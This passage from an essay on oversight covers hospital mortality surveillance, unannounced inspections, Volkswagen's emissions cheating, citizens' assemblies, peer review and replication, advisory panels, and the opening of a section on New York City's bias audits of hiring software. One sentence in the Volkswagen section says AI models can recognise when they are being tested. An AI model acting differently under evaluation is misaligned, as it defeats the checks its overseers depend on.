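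In Shipman's case, the choice of comparison moves the alarm by 12 years, from 1985 to 1997. Police arrested him in 1998, so the earlier alarm could have saved many lives, but the later one would have gained only about a year. The researchers chose the alarm thresholds after the murders were known, and they claim only that the test might have been useful. Shipman killed deliberately, so his case is not an example of institutional drift, though a slow rise in deaths looks much the same on a chart whatever its cause.

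England has since adopted a similar system. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* traces the system to work for the Bristol inquiry. Since 2007, researchers at Imperial College London have used cumulative-sum charts to look for high death rates in 122 groups of diagnoses and procedures at hospitals across England. The alerts were critical in prompting the first investigation of Stafford Hospital.

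Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, followed up 204 mortality alerts from 2011 to 2013. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission, asked hospital trusts to investigate 154 of them. The trusts found care that could be improved in 69% of those cases, and in 25% they thought failings might have affected what happened to patients. These figures suggest that the alerts often point to something real, but the study had no comparison group, and doctors who review a couple of dozen case notes might find something to improve at any hospital.

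Yearly checks can do nearly as well as a running test when they measure outcomes and the problem is large. *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* compared a running test with the public reports that Massachusetts issued each year on deaths after heart-bypass surgery. The researchers set the test to detect a doubling of the odds of death. Of 83 yearly hospital results, the test flagged six and the state's reports flagged five. Because the researchers treated the state's reports as the correct answers, the study could not show that the running test was more accurate.

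### Checks that the auditee can recognise

Periodic audits have another weakness if conduct improves while the auditor is present. In the United States, the Joint Commission, a private body, sends inspectors to hospitals without warning every 18 to 36 months, but the staff know once they have arrived. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used records from 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 to compare patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after.

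Among patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03% died within thirty days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in every 830 admissions, with a plausible range from almost zero to about twice that. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was larger, at 0.38 points. Inspectors chose the weeks and hospitals did not know them in advance, so it is unlikely that healthier patients just happened to arrive then.

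Nobody knows exactly what the staff did differently. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that hospital-acquired infections did not fall, although inspectors watch hand-washing, among other things. The researchers suggest that doctors and nurses paid more attention to everything. The effect faded soon after the inspectors left. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient mortality drops during inspections*, the Joint Commission responded by urging hospitals to treat every week like an inspection week.

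The inspections seem to have been good for patients while they lasted, but inspectors see the hospital performing slightly better than usual. If the usual standard slips while the effort during inspections stays the same, the inspectors may not notice.

Volkswagen's cheating on American emissions tests was deliberate and far more extreme. Regulators tested cars in a laboratory under conditions the company knew in advance. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), counts about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 with software designed to cheat. According to EPA's summary of the government's civil complaint, the software detected when a car was being tested and turned on the full emission controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides.

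In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty for what the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions* called a decade-long scheme. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by finding that emissions measured on the road did not match the laboratory results. More frequent or unannounced tests in the same laboratory would only have produced more passes, because the cars' software responded to the test itself. The same difficulty arises with AI models that recognise when someone is testing them.

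### The costs of fixed standards and constant monitoring

A fixed baseline can preserve a standard that should change. Rasmussen notes that American regulators typically took six to ten years to write detailed rules that were adequate, by which time the technology had often changed. One response was to give employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, which left the details to people who knew the work. This avoids outdated rules but also gives an institution more freedom to decide that its current practice is good enough.

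The hospital's infection committee may be right that older patients make the original limit of 2 in 100 unrealistic. If so, an auditor who insists on it will keep failing a hospital that is doing well, and eventually people will stop taking the audit seriously. The hospital could publish its rate against both the old and new limits, and ask someone outside the hospital to approve the change. This would not settle who was right, but it would keep the original standard visible.

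Adjusting for patients' age and health may not solve the problem, because the adjustment depends on records that the hospital itself keeps. If staff start to record more illnesses for each patient, the expected number of deaths rises and the hospital looks better even if care hasn't changed. Honest recording errors can also distort the adjustment. Cecil and colleagues report that in half of the 154 cases the Care Quality Commission pursued, trusts found problems with how staff had coded patients' conditions.

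Constant monitoring also takes a lot of work. Hospitals reviewed 3,856 sets of patient notes because of the alerts from 2011 to 2013, and investigations that involved such reviews typically took a year. Before that, alert letters took a median of 15 weeks to go out after the death rate crossed the threshold. Cecil and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the alerts are the most efficient way to find poor care.

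Some of this effort goes into false alarms. Each English chart has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm over a year. With 122 charts at each of 154 trusts, there are nearly 19,000 charts, enough for about 19 false alarms a year if every trust treated enough patients in every group. The system produced about 90 alerts a year in total. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but take longer to detect real problems.

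The loss of trust is harder to measure. Imperial College stopped sending alerts for some conditions and procedures after hospitals questioned whether the coding was reliable. That may have been fair to the hospitals, but it left the affected patients without the same protection. A surgeon who doubts the risk adjustment might also turn away the sickest patients, since every death counts toward a running total.

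People can also get used to alarms. The Care Quality Commission asked for an investigation in 79% of cases where a trust had received no alert for the same condition in the previous twelve months, but in only 44% where it had. There may have been good reasons for this, such as an earlier investigation still being under way, and trusts with repeated alerts did report fewer problems with care. But a lasting problem would also produce repeated alerts, and most case files did not record why the regulator had or had not pursued them.

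After losing Challenger, NASA began to log every anomaly and analyse trends, so managers had a long record of foam damage before the Columbia accident. But the safety offices at NASA's space centres still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee, and the shuttle kept flying despite the damage.

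## Can a citizens' assembly hold a government to its purpose?

Better charts might have shown the hospital's managers that infections were rising, but not whether they were right to accept more infections in return for more operations. Most auditors take an institution's purpose as given. Governments that want outsiders to consider the purpose itself have sometimes convened citizens' assemblies, on subjects from abortion to climate policy.

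### How an assembly works

The organisers invite many people at random. They usually draw lots again among those who accept, using quotas so that the members resemble the population in age, sex, region and often education. Over several days or weekends, the members question experts, campaigners and people with direct experience of the problem. They discuss the evidence in small groups, with a facilitator to stop the most talkative from taking over. They then draft recommendations and vote on them.

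Random selection makes it likely that the members will reach the verdict the whole public would reach with the same information. Suppose 60% of the public would support a proposal after hearing the evidence. In a random group of *n* people, the share in favour varies from one draw to the next with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / *n*),

which is about 5 percentage points for 99 people and 10 points for 24. The group of 99 would vote the proposal down about one time in fifty. The group of 24 would fail to give it a majority about one time in five.

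Real assemblies are less reliable than this. Most people turn down the invitation, and those who accept probably care more about politics than their neighbours. Quotas for age and region cannot correct that difference. Members also influence each other, so one persuasive speaker can change many votes.

Members of a citizens' assembly do not owe their jobs or budgets to the institution, so they might notice when it drifts from its purpose. In the hospital example, they could object to running the hospital to maximize the number of operations, even though the ministry pays per operation. They speak for today's public rather than the hospital's founders, so they may also decide that the purpose should change.

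But they can do this only if someone asks them. If the ministry asks how the hospital could shorten its waiting list, the members may suggest evening operations and never discuss which patients the hospital is for.

### When voters have the last word

Ireland's best-known citizens' assembly, made up of 99 citizens and a judge as chair, considered the country's constitutional ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion for any reason. A parliamentary committee then studied the assembly's recommendations, and in May 2018 the government held a referendum in which 66% of voters chose to remove the ban.

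The assembly had no power to bring this about. According to the Citizens' Assembly, the government and parliament agree to consider its recommendations and respond publicly, but do not have to accept them. The referendum was decisive because Irish politicians cannot amend the constitution without one and cannot ignore its result.

The two votes were similar enough to suggest that the assembly was a good guide to what the public would accept. They do not show that it changed anyone's mind, since opinion was already moving towards reform. Its main influence was probably on politicians, who had avoided the subject for years and now had some evidence that voters would not punish them for raising it.

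A later Irish assembly, on gender equality, had less success. It wanted to replace the constitution's reference to women's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to take reasonable measures to support care. The government instead proposed that the state should "strive" to support care within families. In March 2024, 74% of voters rejected this amendment, and 68% rejected another that would have widened the definition of the family. Some opponents of the care amendment thought it too weak, so its defeat is weak evidence of what voters thought of the assembly's own version.

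In the US state of Oregon, a panel's conclusions go straight to voters. Oregonians can propose laws and put them to a statewide vote. In the state's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, about 24 voters chosen by lot spend several days on one proposal and write a short statement about it. The state prints the statement in the official pamphlet it sends to voters.

One of the first panels examined Measure 73, which set longer minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers, and opposed it by 21 votes to 3. The political scientist John Gastil and colleagues ran an online experiment in which some voters, chosen at random, read the panel's statement. About 40% of them supported the measure, compared with about two-thirds of those who had not read it. Measure 73 still passed with 57% of the vote. The experiment measured how much the statement persuaded people who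 were shown it, but many voters never opened the pamphlet.

### Promises and replies

In 2019, after months of protests set off by a planned rise in fuel tax, President Emmanuel Macron of France called a climate convention of 150 citizens. He promised to pass on its proposals "without filter", by putting them to parliament or a referendum or by turning them into regulations. The members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three and said he would take forward the other 146. Reporterre, a French environmental news site, later calculated that the government had adopted about 10% unaltered and rejected more than half. In 2021 the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

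These counts differ partly because they measure different things. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train took less than four hours, and the law that followed set the limit at two and a half hours. A minister can count that proposal as adopted, while a critic can say it was watered down. Nobody had agreed beforehand what "without filter" would mean, and the members had no way to enforce that promise.

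In Belgium's German-speaking Community, a region of about 80,000 people with its own parliament, politicians must by law respond to the recommendations of citizens' assemblies. *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne* (Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps, 2024) describes the process. A permanent Citizens' Council of 24 former assembly members organises the assemblies and follows up their recommendations. Under a 2019 decree, politicians must discuss the recommendations at three public meetings. Citizens present them at the first, politicians say what they intend to do at the second, and a year later politicians report on what they have done. They must give reasons for anything they reject.

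The first two assemblies, on care and on inclusive education, made 45 recommendations between them. Politicians accepted 8 unchanged and 7 with minor changes. They backed another 11 only in altered form, either with a substantially different aim or as inspiration for something else. They said 9 already existed in some form and rejected the other 10.

A defender of the system could report that politicians supported 26 of the 45 recommendations, while a critic could report that they accepted 8. The citizens' aim survived in 15, or one in three. That count covers only what politicians said they supported, because Gebauer and colleagues thought it was too early to judge what the politicians had carried out.

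The citizens probably had little to do with some of that support. The recommendations that politicians accepted in full often matched reforms already under way, such as adding inclusive education to teacher training. Gebauer and colleagues could not tell whether politicians had picked the ideas they already liked. An assembly's influence would be clearer if a government did something it had not wanted to do.

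In its first recommendation, the care assembly asked for several kinds of nursing training that students could move between easily, partly because members thought neighbouring Germany offered young people a better choice. The politicians answered that they could not act without Belgium's other language communities and that the quality of training might fall. They offered instead to make entry easier for students who already had a lower qualification in care.

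*Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, a working paper by Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues based on watching the meetings, reports that some citizens then met an elected official about the training, found the official "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage", and resigned from the Council. At the final public meeting, others accused them of giving up. But politicians then began inviting Council members to committee meetings more often, and the second assembly led to no similar quarrel, although politicians refused nine of its 31 recommendations. Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study The Ostbelgien Model* (2026), a favourable account, mentions new funding to encourage young people into professions such as nursing. The funding addresses the shortage that worried the members, but it is not the reform they asked for.

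A duty to reply to a citizens' assembly makes politicians explain themselves in public, where a weak explanation may embarrass them. It does not make them change their policies, and a politician who expects no embarrassment can satisfy it with a few sentences.

### Who writes the question and picks the experts

Where an audit is placed matters for citizens' assemblies too. The French government asked its citizens' convention how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, in a socially just way. The members had wide freedom to choose the means, but the government had already set the target.

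The Belgian system gives this power to citizens, at least on paper. For the first assembly, the Council considered only topics the public suggested. It received 23 suggestions and dropped 10 because they fell outside the region's powers or were too tied to one place or person. Only two of the remaining 13 collected the 100 signatures they needed, and these became the subjects of the first two assemblies.

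Parliament has since gained more control over the assemblies' topics. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the first five years, reports that at least one topic must now come from the parliamentary body in which all the parties set the agenda. The regional broadcaster BRF reported that the Council would still choose from three proposals. Politicians wanted advice on decisions they were about to make, which should make the advice more useful. The change could also keep the assemblies away from subjects that no party wants to discuss. Velghe and colleagues say that parliament's influence over the agenda needs watching.

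The choice of experts can matter as much as the choice of question. According to *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, by the German direct-democracy campaign group Mehr Demokratie, the members decide whom to hear. At the first two assemblies, the working paper's observers saw the permanent secretary draw up a shortlist, almost entirely of local people, and the members accept it. When the meetings resumed after pandemic interruptions, the moderator summarised the experts' points but generally left out the citizens'.

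Nobody briefed the members on existing policy or the region's powers, which probably explains why so many of the measures they recommended were already in place or were for someone else to carry out. The Council later decided to give members an information booklet. In a region this small, though, the people who know most about nursing homes may well be the people who run them, and an assembly that hears only from them is unlikely to learn how the homes have drifted from their purpose.

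In Ireland, the prime minister appoints the chair and secretary who run a citizens' assembly. Saintraint (2026), in *Gatekeepers or Guardians?*, a commentary by a researcher who studies the Irish model, points out that this conflicts with the OECD's advice that a team at arm's length from the government should run an assembly. Irish civil servants told her and a colleague that the public already trusts them to run core institutions, so it could trust them to run assemblies too. They have a point, since a private contractor would also depend on the government for its next job. But an assembly that judges whether the government has lost sight of its purpose needs more distance from the government than one that advises on a new policy.

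### Ireland's missing legal trigger

A government can also avoid an unwelcome answer by not calling an assembly. In Ireland, according to the official page *About Citizens' Assemblies*, the government proposes each assembly and parliament establishes it. No law lets anyone else start the process. Even the abortion question got onto the agenda through a coalition deal, in which an independent member of parliament made it a condition of supporting a minority government.

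Ireland's government promised four citizens' assemblies in its 2020 programme, including one on the future of education. In May 2023, the education assembly was still awaiting a government decision, according to a written answer published by the Oireachtas (2023), the Irish parliament. The Journal, an Irish news site, reports that it never met, and suggests that the referendum defeats of 2024 may have discouraged the government from holding more assemblies. The next government did not mention any in its 2025 programme. When a member of parliament asked that February for an assembly on Irish unity, the government replied that it was not planning one (*Written Answers Nos. 1-113*, 2025).

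Parliamentarians can ask for a citizens' assembly but cannot insist on one. In June 2026, the Irish parliament's committee on AI recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* shows that the committee had already recommended one before. Even the committee's vice-chair, who belongs to Fine Gael, one of the governing parties, had to call on the government to act.

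Saintraint sees the lack of a trigger as a weakness because it leaves assemblies dependent on the ruling parties and may lead experienced staff to move to other jobs. She also gives the opposing argument that informality allowed the model to improve. Civil servants working on the Dublin and biodiversity assemblies were able to bring the selection of members in-house, pay members, and include residents who were not citizens. A detailed law might have slowed each of these changes.

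The Belgian experience suggests that lawmakers can revise a law as people learn. The Parliament of the German-speaking Community has abolished the 100-signature rule, which few topics met, and cut the number of assemblies from as many as three a year to about one because the staff and Council were overwhelmed. Velghe and colleagues credit the decree, which makes assemblies compulsory, with ensuring that they continue beyond the next election. They are close to the project, having followed it from the start, but parliament's records support their view so far. The sixth assembly's recommendations reached parliament in November 2024, after an election had changed the regional government. Parliament's *Ausschuss II* lists the third public meeting in February 2026 and a final vote in March, sixteen months after the citizens had finished. By then, committees were already replying to a seventh assembly,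 on ageing.

The trigger for an assembly can be simple. A law could require one when enough residents sign a petition, or every few years on a topic that former members choose. The government would then have to repeal the law in public to avoid a question it disliked, whereas the Irish government could avoid one by doing nothing.

### Constraint or cover?

Critics of citizens' assemblies often start by questioning the motives of those who call them. Saintraint warns of forums where people can air grievances but should not expect policy to change. *Towards an Innovative Democracy* (Fiket, Pudar Drasko and Allegretti, 2026), which introduces a collection of new research, cites Macq and Jacquet's earlier finding that politicians often back assemblies more to restore trust in existing institutions than to share power. In the same collection, Petit and Oleart describe European Union citizen panels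 on technology as "citizenwashing", a way of making policy look more legitimate. Such a panel, like a certificate with a narrow scope, may reassure people who never learn what its members were allowed to discuss.

However, a government's motives do not determine what an assembly achieves. Critics accused the Irish government of using its assembly to put off a decision on abortion, but within two years of the assembly's first meeting the country had voted to end the ban. Once members have published a recommendation, the government can no longer claim not to know what informed citizens want, and opponents and journalists can quote the recommendation for years.

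There is little evidence for this effect. Ireland's abortion assembly is the most persuasive example, but it is one case, and supporters cite it more often than assemblies that led to nothing. Nobody has compared similar governments with and without an assembly, as the Gujarat researchers compared factories. None of the assemblies described here set out to judge whether an institution had drifted from its purpose, and their members mostly recommended new policies. The idea that an assembly would detect such drift is therefore based more on how assemblies are designed than on what they have done.

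Laws that guarantee a reply or a regular assembly are rare. Only 14 of the 289 cases in a 2020 OECD database were institutionalised practices, according to *Institutionalization of Participatory Democratic Innovations* (Pudar Drasko and Fiket, 2026). In a later database of research on citizen participation, authorities had acted under a named legal or strategic framework in 17% of cases.

Where such laws exist, they also seem to need political support. Goldfrank and colleagues studied three Latin American schemes and found, according to a summary by Fiket and colleagues, that a firm place in the wider political system mattered more than formal rules. In Hungary, Kovács Szitkay and colleagues found that formal status did not make citizen participation effective, and that participation could support or undermine democracy depending on the political setting.

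Ravazzi's study of Italy, also in the collection, examines a law that governed public debates on large infrastructure projects between 2021 and 2023. The law gave the debates more standing, and project designers became better at explaining their plans and took local people more seriously. But it also made the debates less flexible and turned them into an administrative procedure. Officials paid more attention to following the rules and less to the projects themselves, a problem more familiar from audits.

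## What does scientific review check, and what does it miss?

Citizens' assemblies depend on experts for their facts. Scientists have several ways to check a claim such as the hospital committee's, that older patients explain the rise in infections. In peer review, a journal asks a few researchers in the same field to read a manuscript and advise the editor whether to publish it. In a replication, other researchers repeat a study with new data to see whether they get the same result. A scientific advisory panel is a standing group of experts who weigh the evidence for a government body or judge its work. If the committee wrote up its claim, reviewers would read the paper, other researchers would study infections in other hospitals, and a panel would advise the ministry on whether the evidence justified a higher limit.

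### Errors planted in manuscripts

Editors can test peer reviewers by giving them a paper with known faults. For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on two of the weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports helped them find more.

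*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

Some of these reviewers, chosen at random, were trained in person or with a self-study package. According to ASAPbio, a non-profit that promotes open publishing in biology, they found more major errors than untrained reviewers at first, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, which pools four randomised trials of training, mentoring and feedback, reports no effect on the quality of reviews, though the trials disagreed enough that a modest benefit is still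 possible.

Using more reviewers helps less than an editor might hope. On the first paper, a reviewer found about 29% of the major errors. If all the errors were equally easy to spot and two reviewers worked independently, together they would find

1 − (1 − 0.29)² ≈ 0.50,

or about half. Three reviewers would find about 64%. The real figures are probably lower, because reviewers tend to notice the same things. In all three papers, the error they found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how the researchers had assigned patients to treatments.

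Counts like these can understate what reviewers see. One researcher who had unknowingly taken part in a BMJ test with eight planted errors later wrote to Times Higher Education about listing three fatal flaws, offering to look for more, and stopping there. An editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper. But stopping early does not explain the errors missed by reviewers who did not recommend rejection. In Schroter and colleagues' test, these reviewers found fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation.

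Checklists may improve a narrower kind of review, which checks how a trial is reported. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a clinical trial used an online tool to judge nine aspects of a trial manuscript's reporting. They judged an average of 6.39 correctly, compared with 5.03 in the usual review process. One aspect was whether the authors had switched the main outcome, which can change a trial's conclusion. The other eight covered only whether the authors had described what they did, so a bad trial would pass on those if it was fully described.

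### Reading the paper without the data

By the time a manuscript reaches reviewers, its authors have designed the study, recruited the patients, recorded the measurements, analysed them and decided what to report. Most errors enter during those stages. Reviewers seldom have the data or the computer code, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out, and would rarely have time to check them. If an author misreports a relative risk of 1.07 as 1.70, a 7% increase in risk becomes a 70% increase, and reviewers may see nothing wrong in the manuscript.

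Reviewers can miss a lot of false data when they see only a manuscript and its summary tables. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020), an editor at that British journal, examined 526 trials submitted over three years. Where he had only the manuscript and its summary tables, he found false data in 6 of 373 trials, or 2%. Where he also had a spreadsheet with every patient's measurements, he found false data in 67 of 153, or 44%. He counted impossible values, duplicated rows, copied figures and wrong calculations as false, whether or not anyone had meant to deceive. He thought 40 of the 153 were bad enough that a journal would have had to retract them if it had published them.

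The journal had already published one such trial, after five revisions, when Carlisle obtained the trial's spreadsheet. When he sorted the 536 rows by age, height and weight, he saw that someone had copied whole segments of data. In another case, the authors explained that a medical student had made up the numbers.

The 44% comes from a selected group of trials, so it doesn't estimate the rate in trials generally. Carlisle at first requested spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious, and from spring 2019 the journal requested them for trials from the seven countries that sent it the most papers. Among all submissions, with or without a spreadsheet, he found false data in 4% before the change and 29% after it. False data is unlikely to have suddenly become seven times as common, so most of the increase probably came from examining more spreadsheets. The judgements were one editor's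 opinion, and he admits that distrust of certain countries could have influenced them. He also sometimes found false data only when he opened a spreadsheet for the second or third time.

Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of these trials. Editors had patient-level data for all 35 of the trials with the most serious problems. A standard tool for judging the risk of bias was no substitute for that data. It rated 34% of those 35 trials as high risk, compared with 44% of the trials with milder problems. That makes sense if the tool relies on the reported design, since someone who invents patients can also report a sound design.

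About a third of the trials in which Carlisle found false data were later published, most of them in other journals. Authors choose where to submit and can try again elsewhere, much as a polluting factory in Gujarat could once hire a more lenient auditor. Carlisle also reports that the journal had great difficulty persuading universities to investigate. *Ask, and it shall be given you* reports that for nine months from June 2023, the journal's editors requested patient data and code for every trial they sent to reviewers.

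### Review before the results exist

Some journals offer registered reports, for which reviewers assess the question and methods before anyone knows the results, and the journal decides then whether to publish. Researchers can still correct biased randomisation at that stage. They also have less reason to withhold a disappointing result or to keep reanalysing the data until they find a positive one, because the outcome no longer affects publication.

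*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

Could unpublished failures account for the whole gap? Suppose ordinary studies succeed 44% of the time, every success appears in print, and a share *w* of the failures does too. For successes to make up 96% of published results,

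0.44 / (0.44 + 0.56*w*) = 0.96,

so *w* is about 0.03. Only one failure in thirty would ever appear. That seems extreme, which suggests that something else contributes. Researchers may turn failures into successes by trying several analyses, a practice that registered reports discourage. They may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, in which case part of the gap has nothing to do with review. Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias and fewer false positives are a plausible explanation, but nobody assigned the papers to one format or the other at random.

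The gap looks smaller in sport and exercise science. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found support for the first hypothesis in 70% of registered reports and 86% of ordinary papers. That difference could be due to chance, because there were only ten registered reports. Across all the hypotheses in those papers, the figures were 54% and 79%.

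A low success rate doesn't show quality in itself, since a journal could achieve one by publishing tests of silly ideas. *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), from the Center for Open Science, which promotes the format, provides some more direct evidence. It describes an observational study in which registered reports did better than comparison articles on 19 criteria when other researchers reviewed them.

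Preregistration is a lighter alternative in which researchers publicly file a plan before they start, usually without anyone reviewing it. *Preregistration in practice* compares 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. Both groups reported positive results equally often, which contradicted earlier work and the researchers' own expectations. The preregistered studies more often included a calculation of how many participants they needed.

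The anaesthesia trials suggest that filing a plan may achieve so little partly because the plans often lack detail. Bramley and colleagues found that 93% of the 209 trials had a registration, but only 79% had properly registered their main outcome, and only 5% had registered an analysis plan detailed enough to compare with the paper. Like the auditor who reads the hospital's hygiene forms, an editor who checks only that a registration exists learns that the paperwork was filed, but not whether the paper followed the plan.

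### What a failed replication shows

Replication is science's closest equivalent to a back-check. The engineers in Gujarat returned to the same chimney within days, but a psychologist who repeats an experiment usually recruits different people in a different place, so the results may differ even if both studies were done honestly.

The best-known replication project, by the Open Science Collaboration (2015), repeated psychology experiments. Of the 97 replications with usable figures, 35% gave a statistically significant result, meaning one that chance would produce less than 5% of the time if there were no effect. A newer project, SCORE, covers the social and behavioural sciences more broadly and replicated 163 published claims (Tyner and colleagues, 2026). *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026) compiles figures showing that 64% of those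 replications gave significant results. This percentage includes any significant results that contradict the original claim, so it is not SCORE's success rate. The projects also chose studies from different fields, so the higher figure does not show that research has improved.

Low replication rates seem to fit an argument by John Ioannidis (2005). If researchers test many relationships that do not exist, using studies too small to detect the few that do, most of their significant findings will be false. Van Zwet and colleagues object that this argument treats effects as either real or zero, when very few are exactly zero. A replication can easily fail even when the original finding was right about the direction of the effect.

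Their argument uses the signal-to-noise ratio, *s*, which is the true effect divided by the standard error of its estimate. A result is significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The chance of this is

Φ(*s* − 1.96) + Φ(−*s* − 1.96),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For a positive effect, the first term is the chance of a significant result in the right direction, and the second is the chance of one in the wrong direction.

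| Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of a significant result | Share of significant results in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 91% |
| 1 | 17% | 99% |
| 2 | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 2.8 | 80% | over 99.9% |

If the true effect in every study equaled the standard error of its estimate, only about one replication in six would succeed, yet 99% of the significant findings would have the direction right. In real fields, the ratio of effect to standard error varies between studies. Van Zwet and colleagues estimated how it varies from about 180,000 studies in 16 collections, adjusting for publication bias. They concluded that a significant result usually has the right direction but often has a poor chance of replicating.

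Someone who has to act on the finding may need to know more than the direction of the effect. When the ratio is 1, an estimate has to be nearly twice the true effect to reach significance. That overestimate could badly mislead a patient weighing a drug against its side effects, even if the drug works. The calculation also assumes that the estimates are unbiased before anyone selects which to publish. Biased randomisation or invented patients would break that assumption, and van Zwet and colleagues accept that fraud and questionable research practices remain serious problems.

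A single failed replication is weak evidence that the original claim was false. A low replication rate across a field is good evidence that its individual studies are too noisy to rely on, but it does not show how many of their claims are wrong.

### Advisory panels and who controls them

An advisory panel reads many studies together, so it can catch problems that nobody reviewing a single paper would see. In *Science-based policymaking*, Kurtulmus (2026) imagines a city deciding whether to improve its sea defences. The citizens want moderate caution. Climate scientists estimate a 15% chance of damaging sea-level rise and, to be cautious, raise that estimate by a fifth, to 18%. Economists also raise their estimate of the damage by a fifth, from $125 million to $150 million. When officials multiply the two, they get an expected loss of $27 million instead of $18.75 million. The result is 44%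 too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), although each group was only as cautious as the citizens wanted.

A panel can also make up for a study's narrow scope. Early in the Covid pandemic, a model from Imperial College London projected deaths and demand for intensive care but left out the effects of lockdowns on schooling, mental health and the economy. Critics argue that the omission favoured lockdowns. Kurtulmus replies that this depends on what other evidence ministers had, since the model would be less of a problem alongside good studies of the social costs.

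Governments and panel members may both have reasons to shape the evidence. Kurtulmus warns that either could make a policy look acceptable when the public would otherwise reject it. A panel is more likely to restrain an agency if the law requires the agency to consult it, because the agency then cannot skip the awkward questions. If the agency must publish the advice and explain any departure from it, outsiders can see when the agency has not followed it. Panel members also have less to fear from giving unwelcome advice if the agency cannot dismiss them.

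These protections depend on each other. If the health ministry had to consult a panel before raising the infection limit but could replace its members at will, it could first appoint people who agreed with it. Protecting members from removal would make little difference if the ministry could avoid consulting them or keep their advice secret. Even with all these protections, the ministry could still reject the advice, as Belgian politicians can reject an assembly's recommendations if they give reasons. The case for these rules rests on reasoning about incentives, not on an experiment like the one in Gujarat.

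Security also has a drawback, because voters cannot remove a panel that is mistaken or favors its own profession. Long fixed terms are one compromise, and dividing the power of appointment is another. Jackson (2021), in *Knowledge Institutions in Constitutional Democracies*, argues that universities, statistical offices and similar bodies need independence in applying the standards of their disciplines, but should not all answer to the same people.

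A recent dispute in the United States concerns the authority of expert reviewers rather than who they are. Federal agencies ask scientists to review applications for research grants. On 29 May 2026 the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's office, proposed that senior political appointees should review discretionary grants before agencies award them. CSPO's *The Wrong Gatekeeper*, an essay from a science-policy centre at Arizona State University, explains that the appointees would consider whether a grant fits the national interest and the priorities of the agency and the president, as well as what the administration calls "Gold Standard Science". The scientists' recommendations would remain advisory, so the main change would be who could overrule them.

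Supporters of the rule can argue that elected governments should decide what public money is for. The National Science Foundation already asks scientific reviewers to consider an application's benefits to society as well as its scientific quality. CSPO opposes the rule but accepts part of this argument, saying that research agencies often treated diversity requirements as neutral administration and conservative values as political interference.

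Its main objection is that being a political appointee does not qualify anyone to judge a virology proposal. A later Democratic administration could also use the same power for its own ends, and the questions scientists can get funding to study might then change every four years. CSPO would let scientists judge scientific merit, have Congress define the purposes of research programmes more precisely, and have citizens' panels discuss the values in dispute.

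Each side has a reasonable claim to part of the decision, but a rejected applicant cannot tell from a refusal alone whether the appointee thought the experiment was badly designed or did not want the answer. CSPO suggests that officials who override scientific advice should say openly that they are making a policy judgement.

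## What do audits of deployed AI systems measure?

Many employers use software to score or sort job applications. Rejected applicants often cannot tell why they were turned down, and they may never learn that software played a part. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of these commercial tools, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The ordinance, Local Law 144, has since led to more than a hundred published audits, which researchers and officials have examined in some detail.

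### The impact ratio

The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it every year, and must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

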